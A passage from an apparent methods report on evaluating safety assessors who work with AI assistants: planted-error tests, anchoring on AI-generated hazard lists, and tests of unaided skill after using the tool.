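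However, d′ assumes that the suspicion people feel varies as much among faulty items as among sound ones. Sterchi and colleagues found that this fails for baggage. When they told 31 screeners to flag bags more readily, their d′ fell, although the instruction should not have changed their ability. A possible reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others. The researchers recommend also calculating a version that allows for this, with a slope of 0.5 estimated from a second experiment:

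d<sub>a</sub> = 1.265 × [z(hit rate) − 0.5 × z(false-alarm rate)]

This gives A 1.60 and B 1.36, which reverses the ranking. Planted errors that range from subtle to blatant probably vary in the same way, but the right slope for hazard analyses is unknown. In any case, 30 items are too few to rank two people, because the difference in d′ between A and B is about 0.2 and its standard error is roughly 0.8. The evaluator should report the hit and false-alarm rates, and use the combined measures mainly to compare groups.

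The consequences of each kind of mistake also matter. Suppose a real safety case has 200 steps, two of which are faulty. At the same rates, A would flag one or two of the faulty steps and about 40 sound ones, while B would flag about one faulty step and 10 sound ones. A may be the more useful reviewer if investigating a flag takes ten minutes, but her colleagues may start ignoring her if each flag takes a week of simulator work.

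RobotCorp's plan provisionally has the expert who planted the errors decide which objections are false alarms. That expert knows where the errors are but may be too quick to dismiss an objection to a passage he considers sound. A second expert should judge the objections that don't match a planted error, without knowing who raised them, and any that are right should count in the reviewer's favour.

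### How many errors to plant

Three planted errors are too few to judge one reviewer. If she has a 70% chance of catching each error, and the catches are independent, she finds all three only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Even a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would fail RobotCorp's test more than a quarter of the time. Catching two out of three is consistent with almost any level of ability, since the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 9% to 99%.

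With ten planted errors and a pass mark of eight, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors passes 93% of the time, compared with 73% when she had to find all three. A reviewer who catches half of errors passes 5% of the time, down from 13%. The test still classifies people in between poorly, since a reviewer who catches 70% of errors passes 38% of the time. An evaluator who has to decide about such a reviewer needs more errors or another kind of test.

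Ten errors in one short analysis would look absurd, so the evaluator should spread them over several extracts and leave some extracts without errors. This takes experts more time, especially if they check each error as described earlier. A company that can plant only three errors can still learn from what each person says about them, but it should not use the result to pass or fail anyone.

Demanding that reviewers find every error is also unrealistic in a longer test. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which more than 400 reviewers for a medical journal examined each of three papers, each containing nine planted major errors. The reviewers found about three of the nine on average. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in several similar experiments, no reviewer found every error and some found none. Safety assessors may do better,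 since they have more time and know the subject more closely, but the evaluator should still base the pass mark on a pilot.

### What a good score may mean

A reviewer can score well because she is a good proofreader. In Oertel's experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of self-rated programming skill was associated with 37% less time per error, a larger difference than the one between self-written and AI-assisted code. To separate general skill from knowledge of the autopilot, the evaluator can add an analysis of an unfamiliar system and plant similar errors in it. A reviewer who does much better on the autopilot knows something about it, while one who does equally well on both is probably finding errors by careful reading.

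It also helps to ask reviewers for their reasons. One reviewer might flag the figure of a tenth of a second because another page gives a full second. Another might explain that, at a tenth of a second, the autopilot would disconnect in ordinary turbulence, which could make working sensors disagree briefly. Both deserve credit for finding the error, but only the second reviewer has shown any understanding of the safeguard, so the explanation needs its own score, as it does in a prediction task.

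Being tested also makes people more careful. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people become more anxious to avoid mistakes when someone is watching them search. People also miss more faults when faults are rare. In a simulated baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed targets four times as often when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. A third of the items in the 30-item session are faulty, far more than in a competent safety case. A reviewer who catches 80% of the faults in the session may therefore catch a much smaller share in ordinary work.

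Airports deal with this problem by testing screeners while they work. A computer inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. European rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they fall below a minimum hit rate. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one airport.

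They also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Since such images are probably easier to spot than real threats, the 88% is likely too high. The scores are still useful for comparing people, because screeners who catch more inserted threats also do better in a separate certification test.

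Safety reviewers could not copy this system directly. A screener sees many bags in a shift, so results accumulate quickly, while an assessor may review only a few cases a year. A fake bomb also disappears as soon as the screener responds to it, but an error planted in a live case could remain in somebody's notes.

There is little reason to expect planted errors to improve the review itself either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked mixed in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. In the breast-screening study, inserting test images did no better than having two people screen each case. A company that wants better reviews might get more from adding a second reviewer.

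Participants' suspicion is a particular problem when an evaluator wants to know whether an AI tool makes people less critical. Giving everyone the same warning may help passive readers most and hide the difference she wants to measure. Once participants have agreed to exercises that may include altered documents, she could instead run the session in two stages. First she asks whether they would approve the analysis, and why. Then she tells them that it may contain errors and asks them to look again. Someone who approves it at first but finds most of the errors after the warning understood enough to find them but had not been looking.

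## Measuring the hazards that reviewers stop looking for

A hazard table can be correct in every row and still narrow what its reader thinks about. Finding every planted error shows only that an assessor can judge what is on the page. Suppose the generated table for the autopilot has thirty sound rows on sensors, software and actuators. The assessor may spend her whole day on those and never ask whether a lone pilot would notice the autopilot disconnecting at night. If she had started with a blank page, she might have written that hazard down in the first ten minutes. To detect the loss, the evaluator has to compare the hazards people identify when they have the table with those they identify when they don't.

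Psychologists studied a version of this problem long before language models. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to evaluate a diagram that sorted the reasons why "a car fails to start" into branches. Participants were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". If a branch is removed, its probability should move to the branch labelled "all other", but *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) reports that people move only part of it, mainly, it seems, because they judge likelihood by the causes that come to mind. These experiments measured probability estimates rather than hazards found, but they suggest that careful reading alone won't reveal an omission.

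### The competence shadow

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) applies the idea to AI-generated safety analysis. Siddique argues that an AI tool may have thorough knowledge of the standards but lack operational experience, familiarity with the setting and practical judgement. An engineer who starts from the tool's output tends to overlook the hazards it omits. He describes four mechanisms and assigns each a value for the share of the engineer's ability to find further hazards that remains.

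| Mechanism | What happens to the engineer | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The AI's categories define what counts as a hazard, and others become harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | Checking the AI's rows takes up time she would have spent searching | 0.3 |
| Doubt | She drops a hazard she found herself because the AI did not list it | 0.7 |
| Compressed time | Her managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule | 0.6 |

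The first three values multiply to 0.168, and compressed time reduces that to about 0.10. The engineer would therefore find hazards at about a tenth of her usual rate when the AI has missed them.

Siddique supposes that an unaided engineer finds 85% of all hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the AI goes first and one engineer reviews its work, the expected share is the AI's 65% plus whatever she finds among the remaining 35%:

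0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

The engineer and the tool together find 68% of the hazards, 17 percentage points less than the engineer would have found alone. Most of the fall from 89% to 68% comes from reduced attention, which alone lowers the result to 72%.

### Four ways of working

The remedy, in Siddique's view, is to change the order of work rather than the tool. He compares four arrangements.

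| Way of working | Who does what | Share of hazards found, by his figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI drafts the analysis and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analyses, merged | Three engineers and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| AI for clerical tasks only | Engineers do all the safety reasoning, and the AI formats tables and cross-references standards | 84% |
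| Human first | An engineer completes her own analysis, then asks the AI what she missed | 90% |

Some tools fall between these categories. Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes an assistant that derives requirements from a description of the system and has an engineer correct them before it proposes hazards. This should keep it from proposing hazards based on a misreading of the design. However, the engineer still sees the AI's hazards before she has thought of her own, so an evaluator should treat the tool as AI first.

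Several of Siddique's numbers need correcting. He says that AI first does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of hazards, but his own formula gives about 84%. The engineer finds 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or 8.57%, of what the AI misses, so the break-even point is:

(0.85 − 0.0857) ÷ (1 − 0.0857) = 0.836

An AI that found 74% would bring the total to only 76%. A company that relied on the published threshold could therefore approve a tool that lowers the total by nine percentage points.

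The figure for independent analyses compares three engineers and an AI with a single engineer. For one engineer and the AI, the same formula gives 84%, slightly below the unaided baseline. For three engineers, it gives 87.8% without the AI and 87.9% with it, so almost all of the apparent benefit comes from the extra engineers.

The result for human first leaves out compressed time, which by Siddique's definition affects the engineer's initial analysis. If her managers cut the schedule as severely as in the AI-first example, human first finds about 67% of hazards, which is no better than AI first. Human first beats the unaided engineer only if she keeps at least 92% of her usual ability in that initial analysis. A company that adopted human first and halved the schedule could lose all the benefit it expected, although Siddique may be right that managers cut less time when the procedure makes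 the need for it obvious.

### How much ability survives

Siddique says that his values are illustrative, that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and that his qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values. With his figures for the engineer and the AI, using AI breaks even once the engineer keeps about 67% of her ability to find what the AI missed. His example leaves her with 10%, so the values could be far off without changing the conclusion. But a shadow mild enough to leave her with more than 67% would reverse it.

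*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic by assuming that a person and an AI miss hazards independently. A person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 60% would then together miss only 8% (0.2 × 0.4), and adding an AI could only help. Siddique's formula gives a similar result without the shadow, where his engineer and AI together find about 95%. The two papers also differ less in practice than they seem to, because *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* expects the most benefit when the AI audits in parallel with the person.

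A list from an AI might even widen the search for hazards. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests that language models can get around the confirmation bias that makes engineers miss failures. For example, a row about an iced sensor could remind someone to ask about its heater. The paper evaluates its tool partly by how many generated items an engineer selects as valid, but that count does not measure whether the list widened or narrowed the search for items missing from it.

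The value for attention is particularly doubtful. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking, and assumes that someone with 30% of her time left for searching finds 30% as much. People usually find the obvious hazards early, so the loss should be smaller. On the other hand, the formula ignores the time it takes to reject bad suggestions. Siddique cites a study of hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs), in which a team asks how each part of a design could depart from its purpose. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that four language models generated were valid.

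### The closest experiment

There seem to be no experiments on anchoring in AI-assisted hazard analysis, and Siddique calls for controlled studies. The closest evidence comes from code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of short programs containing planted problems. They did a third of the reviews unaided, and for another third they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), which they could edit or add to.

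Unaided reviews and reviews that started from ChatGPT's both caught a median of 50% of the planted problems, even though ChatGPT's review already contained 42% of them on average. If the developers had searched as well as usual, and the problems ChatGPT missed were no harder to find than the rest, they should have caught about 71%. Catching only 50% implies that they found roughly 14% of what ChatGPT missed, a little over a quarter of the unaided rate. Siddique's values, without compressed time, imply about 17% of the unaided rate.

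This estimate is crude because it mixes a median with an average and assumes that the developers kept all of ChatGPT's correct findings. ChatGPT also probably caught the easier problems, which would make the estimate overstate the shadow. The experiment is also small, and a rough 95% interval for the effect of starting from ChatGPT's review runs from halving the odds of catching a given problem to doubling them.

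The evidence that the developers looked in fewer places is better. Together, those who worked unaided commented on 484 different lines of code, while those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371. Tufano and colleagues point out that the unaided developers also differed more from one another in where they looked. If a company has several people review an analysis because they notice different things, giving them all the same AI draft may remove much of the benefit.

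Reviews that started from ChatGPT's review listed 11.8 problems on average, against 7.7 for unaided reviews, so a simple count of findings would have favoured the tool. But ChatGPT's additional findings were less severe than the planted problems, averaging 1.6 against 2.2 when two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The tool also didn't save time or make the reviewing developers more confident.

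*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites this experiment as a reason not to trust generated reviews too much. Newer models would probably list more of the planted problems, so a narrowed search would do less harm. For the last third of the reviews, the researchers supplied a list of every planted problem and presented it as AI-generated. The developers kept nearly all of it and usually reported every problem. A narrowed search does no harm when the list is complete, but in a real hazard analysis nobody can know whether the list is complete.

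### A plan for measuring the shadow

An evaluator can replace Siddique's assumed values with measurements. She randomly assigns engineers to an AI-first, human-first or unaided group, and gives everyone the same total time to analyse the same part of the autopilot. To measure the effect of a shorter schedule, she can add a second AI-first group with 60% of that time. All the engineers should already know the method of analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that people who work in system safety need a few weeks to learn STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands and missing feedback in a control system.

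The evaluator should generate the AI's list once, before the experiment, and give all the AI-first engineers the same copy. The human-first engineers should see that list only after submitting their own analyses, which is the order Tufano and colleagues suggest for code review. In Siddique's version, the AI reads the engineer's analysis before responding, so it may divide up the problem the same way she did. His example assumes that the AI then misses 30% of what it would otherwise find. A fixed list avoids this influence and makes the groups easier to compare, but a company that plans to use the interactive version should test that too.

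A separate panel of experts then builds the reference hazard list, and the evaluator scores everyone against it. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) used a suitable procedure for fairness hazards. Two analysts worked independently, and people from the organisation checked whether the hazards matched their practice and whether any risks were missing. For the autopilot, two flight-safety engineers could each write a list without seeing the AI's, and pilots and maintenance staff could then add any missing hazards.

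The panel also needs a rule for how finely to divide hazards. If one engineer writes "sensor fault" and another writes "ice on the sensor", "broken wire" and "wrong calibration", the second shouldn't score three times as much unless the differences matter for safety. After the experiment, the panel judges every proposed hazard that is not on its list, without knowing whether it came from an engineer or the AI, and adds the valid ones. The panel should mark which hazards are serious, since a long list of trivial ones can hide a drop in the number of serious ones found. Panel members should expect some disagreement, because the two developers who rated severity for Tufano agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.315).

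Researchers already use reference lists to test the tools themselves. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, compared generated worksheets with one that experts had prepared. To measure the hazards that reviewers stop looking for, the evaluator has to score the engineers' final lists and count the hazards that the AI left out separately. Suppose the reference list has 40 hazards and the AI's list contains 26 of them. The averages might look like this (the numbers are invented).

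| Group | Found among the AI's 26 | Found among the other 14 | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| AI first | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| Human first | 25 | 7 | 32 |

The AI-first group produced a better list than the unaided group, so the tool improved efficacy. But its members found only three of the 14 hazards that the AI had missed, 43% as many as the unaided engineers found. This percentage is the most useful measure of the shadow. Both groups face the same 14 hazards, so the comparison is fair even if these are harder to find than the rest. A figure above 100% would mean that the AI's list had helped people think of other hazards.

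A small experiment will detect only a large effect. If scores on the 14 hazards have a standard deviation of 2, the evaluator needs about 16 engineers per group for a good chance of detecting a loss of two hazards, and about 63 per group to detect a loss of one.

The evaluator can also look for what causes a loss. Tufano and colleagues used software that logged what developers did in their editor. The evaluator could similarly record how long each engineer spends checking the AI's rows and how long they spend searching for new hazards. Some of this time will be hard to classify, because checking a row often gives an engineer an idea for another.

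To measure doubt, she asks everyone to note each possible hazard as soon as they think of it, then counts how many of the valid ones are in the final version. Unaided engineers drop some of their ideas too, so she needs to know how often they do for comparison. The Embassy of Good Science's *A case study on safety engineers using AI tools* recommends recording why engineers accept, change or reject an AI's suggestions. A record of why they dropped their own ideas would be at least as useful here.

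She shouldn't multiply these measurements together the way Siddique multiplies his values. An engineer who spends less time searching also has fewer chances to think outside the AI's categories, so multiplying might count the same loss twice. The ratio for the missed hazards already includes both effects.

The same plan can test changes to the tool. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis assistant that is instructed to say it may have missed hazards in specific areas and to ask the engineer for more. This could prompt engineers to resume searching, but they may look only in the areas it names. Users' preferences are a poor guide to which version works best. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company tried one tool that reviewed code upfront and another that answered questions on demand. Overall they preferred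 the upfront review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. If safety engineers have similar preferences, a company that lets them choose will often end up with the AI's analysis coming before their own.

### The guideword sweep

The number of hazards an engineer finds is only indirect evidence of how well she understands the system. One engineer may find many because she remembers a checklist from an earlier aircraft, while another who understands the autopilot well may find few because she stopped searching when the AI's table looked finished. A second stage can help separate these cases. The evaluator takes the AI away, tells everyone that hazards are missing, and gives them a structured way to search.

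The 90-minute sweep that Barrett and colleagues devised for RobotCorp would suit this stage. Its six guidewords, adapted from HAZOP, are No, Partial, Wrong Level, Deferred, Assumed and As-If. An engineer might apply them to the step in which the pilot takes over from the autopilot. Under "No", she would consider whether the pilot might never respond. Under "Partial", she would consider whether he might take the controls but leave the nose-down trim in place, and under "Deferred", whether he might respond after ten seconds instead of three. "Assumed" might lead her to ask whether anyone has checked that he can hear the warning through his headset.

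If the AI-first engineers catch up with the unaided ones during the sweep, they probably missed hazards only because they had not been looking for them. If they remain behind, the AI's categories may still be influencing what they look for, or they may have learned less about the autopilot. Explanation and prediction tasks can help distinguish between these two possibilities.

RobotCorp's pass mark of two new and credible defeaters depends too much on the quality of the analysis, since almost anyone could find two in a poor analysis and an excellent engineer might find only one in a thorough analysis. It would be fairer to have everyone sweep the same material and compare their findings with the reference list. The guidewords also frame what reviewers look for, and they work best on steps that somebody has already described. In another of Barrett's tests, the decision-maker imagines herself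 as a saboteur inside the company, which might reveal deliberate misuse that a sweep of the normal procedure would miss.

### Nobody has the complete list

Siddique's 85% is a share of all the hazards that exist, and nobody can measure that total. He acknowledges that some failures become known only through incidents, often years after the design is final. He also expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system, none of them wrong. The severity of a hazard also depends on the setting. In his example, an unexpected movement of a robot's arm is a minor problem in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia.

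An evaluator should therefore report an engineer's score as 60% of the hazards the panel found, never as 60% of all hazards. The evaluator can roughly estimate how many hazards were missed by comparing two panels that worked separately. Suppose one panel lists 40 hazards, the other lists 36, and 30 appear on both lists. The second panel found 75% of the first panel's hazards. If it also found 75% of all hazards, there would be 48 in total. The two panels found 46 between them, so about two would be missing.

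That estimate is probably too low. It is accurate only if the panels' misses are independent, but engineers who trained together and read the same standards tend to overlook the same things. The two panels could agree closely and still miss every hazard that arises from flying with one pilot. At least one panel should include people with a different background, such as accident investigators or pilots from another airline.

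Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the percentages, because every group is scored against the same incomplete list. They can still mislead if the panel and the AI miss the same hazards. An unaided engineer might suggest a hazard that neither of them listed, and the panel might reject it because it looks unfamiliar. The evaluator should keep all the original lists, including the ideas that people dropped. If an incident later reveals a hazard that the panel missed or rejected, she can add it to the reference list and check which groups had thought of it.

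## Testing people after the assistant is removed

In the guideword sweep, an engineer works without the AI for 90 minutes, just after finishing an analysis with it. A company may also want to know how weeks or months of using an assistant affect the people who rely on it. Their finished work can't show this, because the assistant helped produce it, so the evaluator has to test them with the assistant switched off.

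Fan uses K0 for what a person can do unaided before a period of using the tool, and K1 for what that person can do unaided afterwards. The change is ΔK = K1 − K0. By Fan's definition, K1 should also cover whether the ability lasts and extends to new problems.

People improve with practice, so a positive ΔK does not show that the tool taught them anything. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 124 adults who were randomly assigned to three groups and solved logic puzzles in three phases. Each puzzle gave five clues for putting six objects in order. Everyone worked unaided in the first and last phases. In the 20-minute middle phase, one group still had no help, while the other two could give up a fraction of a point to see where one object belonged. One of these two groups had to give up more of a point than the other. The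 researchers measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute.

From the first phase to the last, people with cheap help improved by 1.32 objects a minute and people with no help improved by 1.95, so the estimated effect of cheap help is 1.32 − 1.95, or −0.63. The evidence for this loss is weak (p just under 0.10 on a one-sided test, or about 0.2 on the usual two-sided one). ΔK still needs a comparison group, because an evaluator who tested only the people with cheap help might conclude that the tool had made them better at puzzles.

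Wu and colleagues also report that people who had asked for help scored 3.42 in the last phase, against 3.86 for those who had not. This comparison is weaker evidence about cause, because people chose whether to ask. Of the 75 who never asked, 33 could have, and they may have found the puzzles easier. The help also differed from a real assistant's because it was always right and never explained anything, so nobody could learn by asking why.

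Scores from the middle phase did not accurately predict what people could do alone. When Wu and colleagues used them to predict scores in the last phase, the predictions averaged 0.22 too high for people who had used the help and 0.15 too low for everyone else.

### Defending the case without help

Bloomfield suggests testing whether a reviewer can still defend the Understanding Basis, the argument that the available understanding is good enough for the decision, once automated help is removed. A reviewer who can't defend it has built up unnoticed epistemic debt. He doesn't say how to run such a test, but an evaluator could do it as follows.

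Suppose an assessor has spent two weeks reviewing the autopilot's safety case with an assistant. Two engineers then question her for an hour with the assistant switched off. She keeps the safety case, the design data and any notes she wrote herself, since she would have them at a real review meeting. She can't keep the assistant's summaries, because she could read out its answers from them.

The engineers put a list of doubts to her, some valid and some not. They might suggest that a loose connector could make a sensor give a false high reading for half a second at a time. She should accept this doubt, because the autopilot disconnects only when the readings disagree for a full second. They might also suggest that a single sensor reading too low would push the nose down. She should reject this doubt, because the autopilot acts on the higher reading. Accepting a valid doubt should earn as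 many marks as rejecting an invalid one, because otherwise someone who defends every line of the case will look like the strongest candidate.

### When to test, and on what

The assessor may not need her understanding of the autopilot until a year after her review, when the supplier changes a sensor, so the evaluator should test her at the end of the review and again some weeks or months later. Fan cites a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot took a surprise test 45 days later. They scored 11 percentage points lower than students who had studied traditionally.

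Repeating the same questions would partly test memory of the first test, but a new set might be harder or easier. The evaluator can write two sets of similar difficulty and give half the people the first set before the period of use and the second set after it. The other half take them in the opposite order.

People who have worked with an assistant for months may also do badly at first because working alone feels strange. The evaluator can reduce this effect by giving everyone an hour of unaided practice on an unrelated system before the test. She should also compare early answers with later ones. If the gap between the groups closes within half an hour, unfamiliarity probably caused it. Such a gap matters mainly in jobs where someone has to act at once.

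The test also needs supervision. Fan describes an online learning platform where, after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on supervised retention tests and better on unsupervised ones. A company that emailed its engineers an "unassisted" test could easily record an improvement while their ability declined.

### What the learning trials found

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Bastani and colleagues' 2025 trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Fan reports that students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A third group, whose version gave hints instead of solutions, scored 127% higher on the practice problems. Their exam scores showed no detectable loss, though a small one is possible. Because Bastani and colleagues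 randomly assigned the versions, the difference between them is much better evidence about design than a comparison of people who chose different ways of working.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three shorter trials. Participants practised fractions or reading comprehension with or without GPT-5, which already had the answer to each problem. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone. The last column gives the difference in solved questions as Cohen's d, in units of standard deviations.

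| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The −0.42 that Fan reports for all 1,222 people applies only to the reading trial. The largest trial, the second on fractions, found a loss about half that size.

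The first trial probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost many more of its weakest members. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues excluded people based on a test taken before the practice, and the two groups lost similar shares. Evaluators should likewise base exclusions only on what people did before they had the tool.

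The second trial also partly addressed the unfamiliarity problem. People without AI had a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, and it disappeared when the AI group lost the assistant, so both groups lost something from the screen. However, three questions are too few to show whether the AI group would have recovered with more practice.

In all three trials, the gap in skipped questions was about half the gap in solved ones. Some of the loss may come from people giving up, although they might have got the skipped questions wrong anyway. Liu and colleagues told participants in the fractions trials that wrong answers carried no penalty. An assessor whose name goes on the report would probably try harder, but an evaluator should still record whether people answered wrongly or stopped trying.

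*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a benefit from using AI. It gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the sessions allowed AI. Everyone then took a short test without it, and a longer one a week later. They didn't know the second test was coming, and only 5% had looked anything up in the meantime.

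Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. This is a gain of 0.28 standard deviations (the 0.27 quoted earlier from Fan probably comes from a previous version of the paper). A week later, the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.068). That is 54% of the original gain in points but 75% in standard deviations, so how much of the benefit lasted depends on the unit.

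The later result is less precise but in one way more trustworthy, because nobody broke the rules in the second session. On the first test, more students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules, and excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. The AI group's unaided essays in the week of the second session were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations.

These trials' results may differ from Liu's because people used the AI for different things. Liu's participants were practising skills they largely had already, with an assistant that could supply every answer. Contractor and Reyes's students had to learn something new in a fixed time. More than half of those allowed AI asked it to explain concepts, and the group spent more of its time reading and searching and less writing. An assessor who asks an assistant how the autopilot compares its sensors is more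 like these students, while one who asks only whether the safety case is acceptable is more like someone copying the answer to a fraction problem.

Neither result comes from people doing their normal jobs. The participants had little at stake, and most had the AI for less than an hour.

### Professionals who worked without the tool

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence from professionals. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some hospitals use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their hospitals introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures. The share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives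 a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall, such as a change in patients, staffing or workload between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but, according to a media release on Scimex, they stress the limits of the design and call for more research.

A separate trial in Norway, which began in 2021, found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced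 doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%.

The apparent lasting gain in the last figure almost disappeared in an analysis that allowed for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change). The less experienced group's average rose partly because three of its doctors, who had all started with below-average rates, performed 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase and so contributed less to the average.

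The Norwegian study does not rule out a loss among experienced doctors either. The 95% interval for their odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń found. The study also had no comparison group, so gains from ordinary experience could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different situations. Budzyń's doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If both results are right, people may search less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once the help is gone. An evaluator who wants to know about everyday work should therefore test people both during the period of use and after it.

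Other colonoscopy studies are more favourable to AI. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection rates held steady. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary, describes this result as reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues reply that the doctors may simply have improved over so long a period. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors worked better unaided after training with AI, but they looked back at the records of only six doctors.

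*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises two studies of office work that are closer to what assessors do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during outages of a call centre's AI assistant, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months, then tested them on a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who had never had it. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. An evaluator who reported only the average would have missed the juniors whom the tool may have harmed.

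### Lost skill and missing knowledge

The colonoscopy studies measured a general skill that doctors use on every patient. An assessor needs general skills too, such as spotting a weak argument in any safety case, but she also needs to understand the particular autopilot she is assessing. If she does badly without the assistant, she may have lost some general skill, or she may never have learned how the autopilot works.

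To measure a loss of general skill, the evaluator needs K0, so she tests the assessor on an unfamiliar system before the period of use and on another of similar difficulty afterwards. An expert's skill is unlikely to fade in two weeks, so the second test makes sense only after months of use. She also needs a comparison group, because assessors gain experience or change jobs in the meantime.

The assessor knew almost nothing about the autopilot before she opened the safety case, so she has no useful K0 for understanding it. The evaluator should instead compare her K1 with that of similar assessors who reviewed the same case without AI. A gap between people who worked with and without AI can appear in a single afternoon, as it did in Shen and Tamkin's study of developers learning a new programming library. The evaluator should still measure each assessor's general skill at the start, because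 a strong assessor will learn more about any system.

Giving the assessor both tests shows which problem she has. If she still finds the flaws in an unfamiliar system but can't defend the autopilot's case, she has kept her general skill and probably let the assistant do too much of this review. If she can defend the autopilot's case but does much worse than before on unfamiliar systems, she has probably lost practice, which will show when she reviews the next new aircraft.

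A junior engineer who has always worked with AI may never have developed the general skill. In that case, K0 and K1 will both be low, and ΔK will show no loss. To detect this, the evaluator would have to compare her with engineers who trained without the tool, or with the standard her job requires.

### "The tool will always be there"

Engineers routinely use calculators and simulators, and they aren't expected to design an aircraft without them. If a company will always have its AI assistant, a test of unaided skill seems to measure performance in a situation that will never arise.

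Some medical evidence supports this objection. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. That gain is more than twice the loss Budzyń found, so a hospital that never switched the AI off might still find more adenomas even if its doctors' unaided skill declined. In another trial, doctors scored 74% on written diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. For such cases, the model's score might reasonably matter more than the doctors'.

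For clerical work, the objection is right. If an assistant formats hazard tables or checks that every row points to an existing requirement, the company loses little when an engineer forgets how to do this by hand, because the work can usually wait until the assistant is available again.

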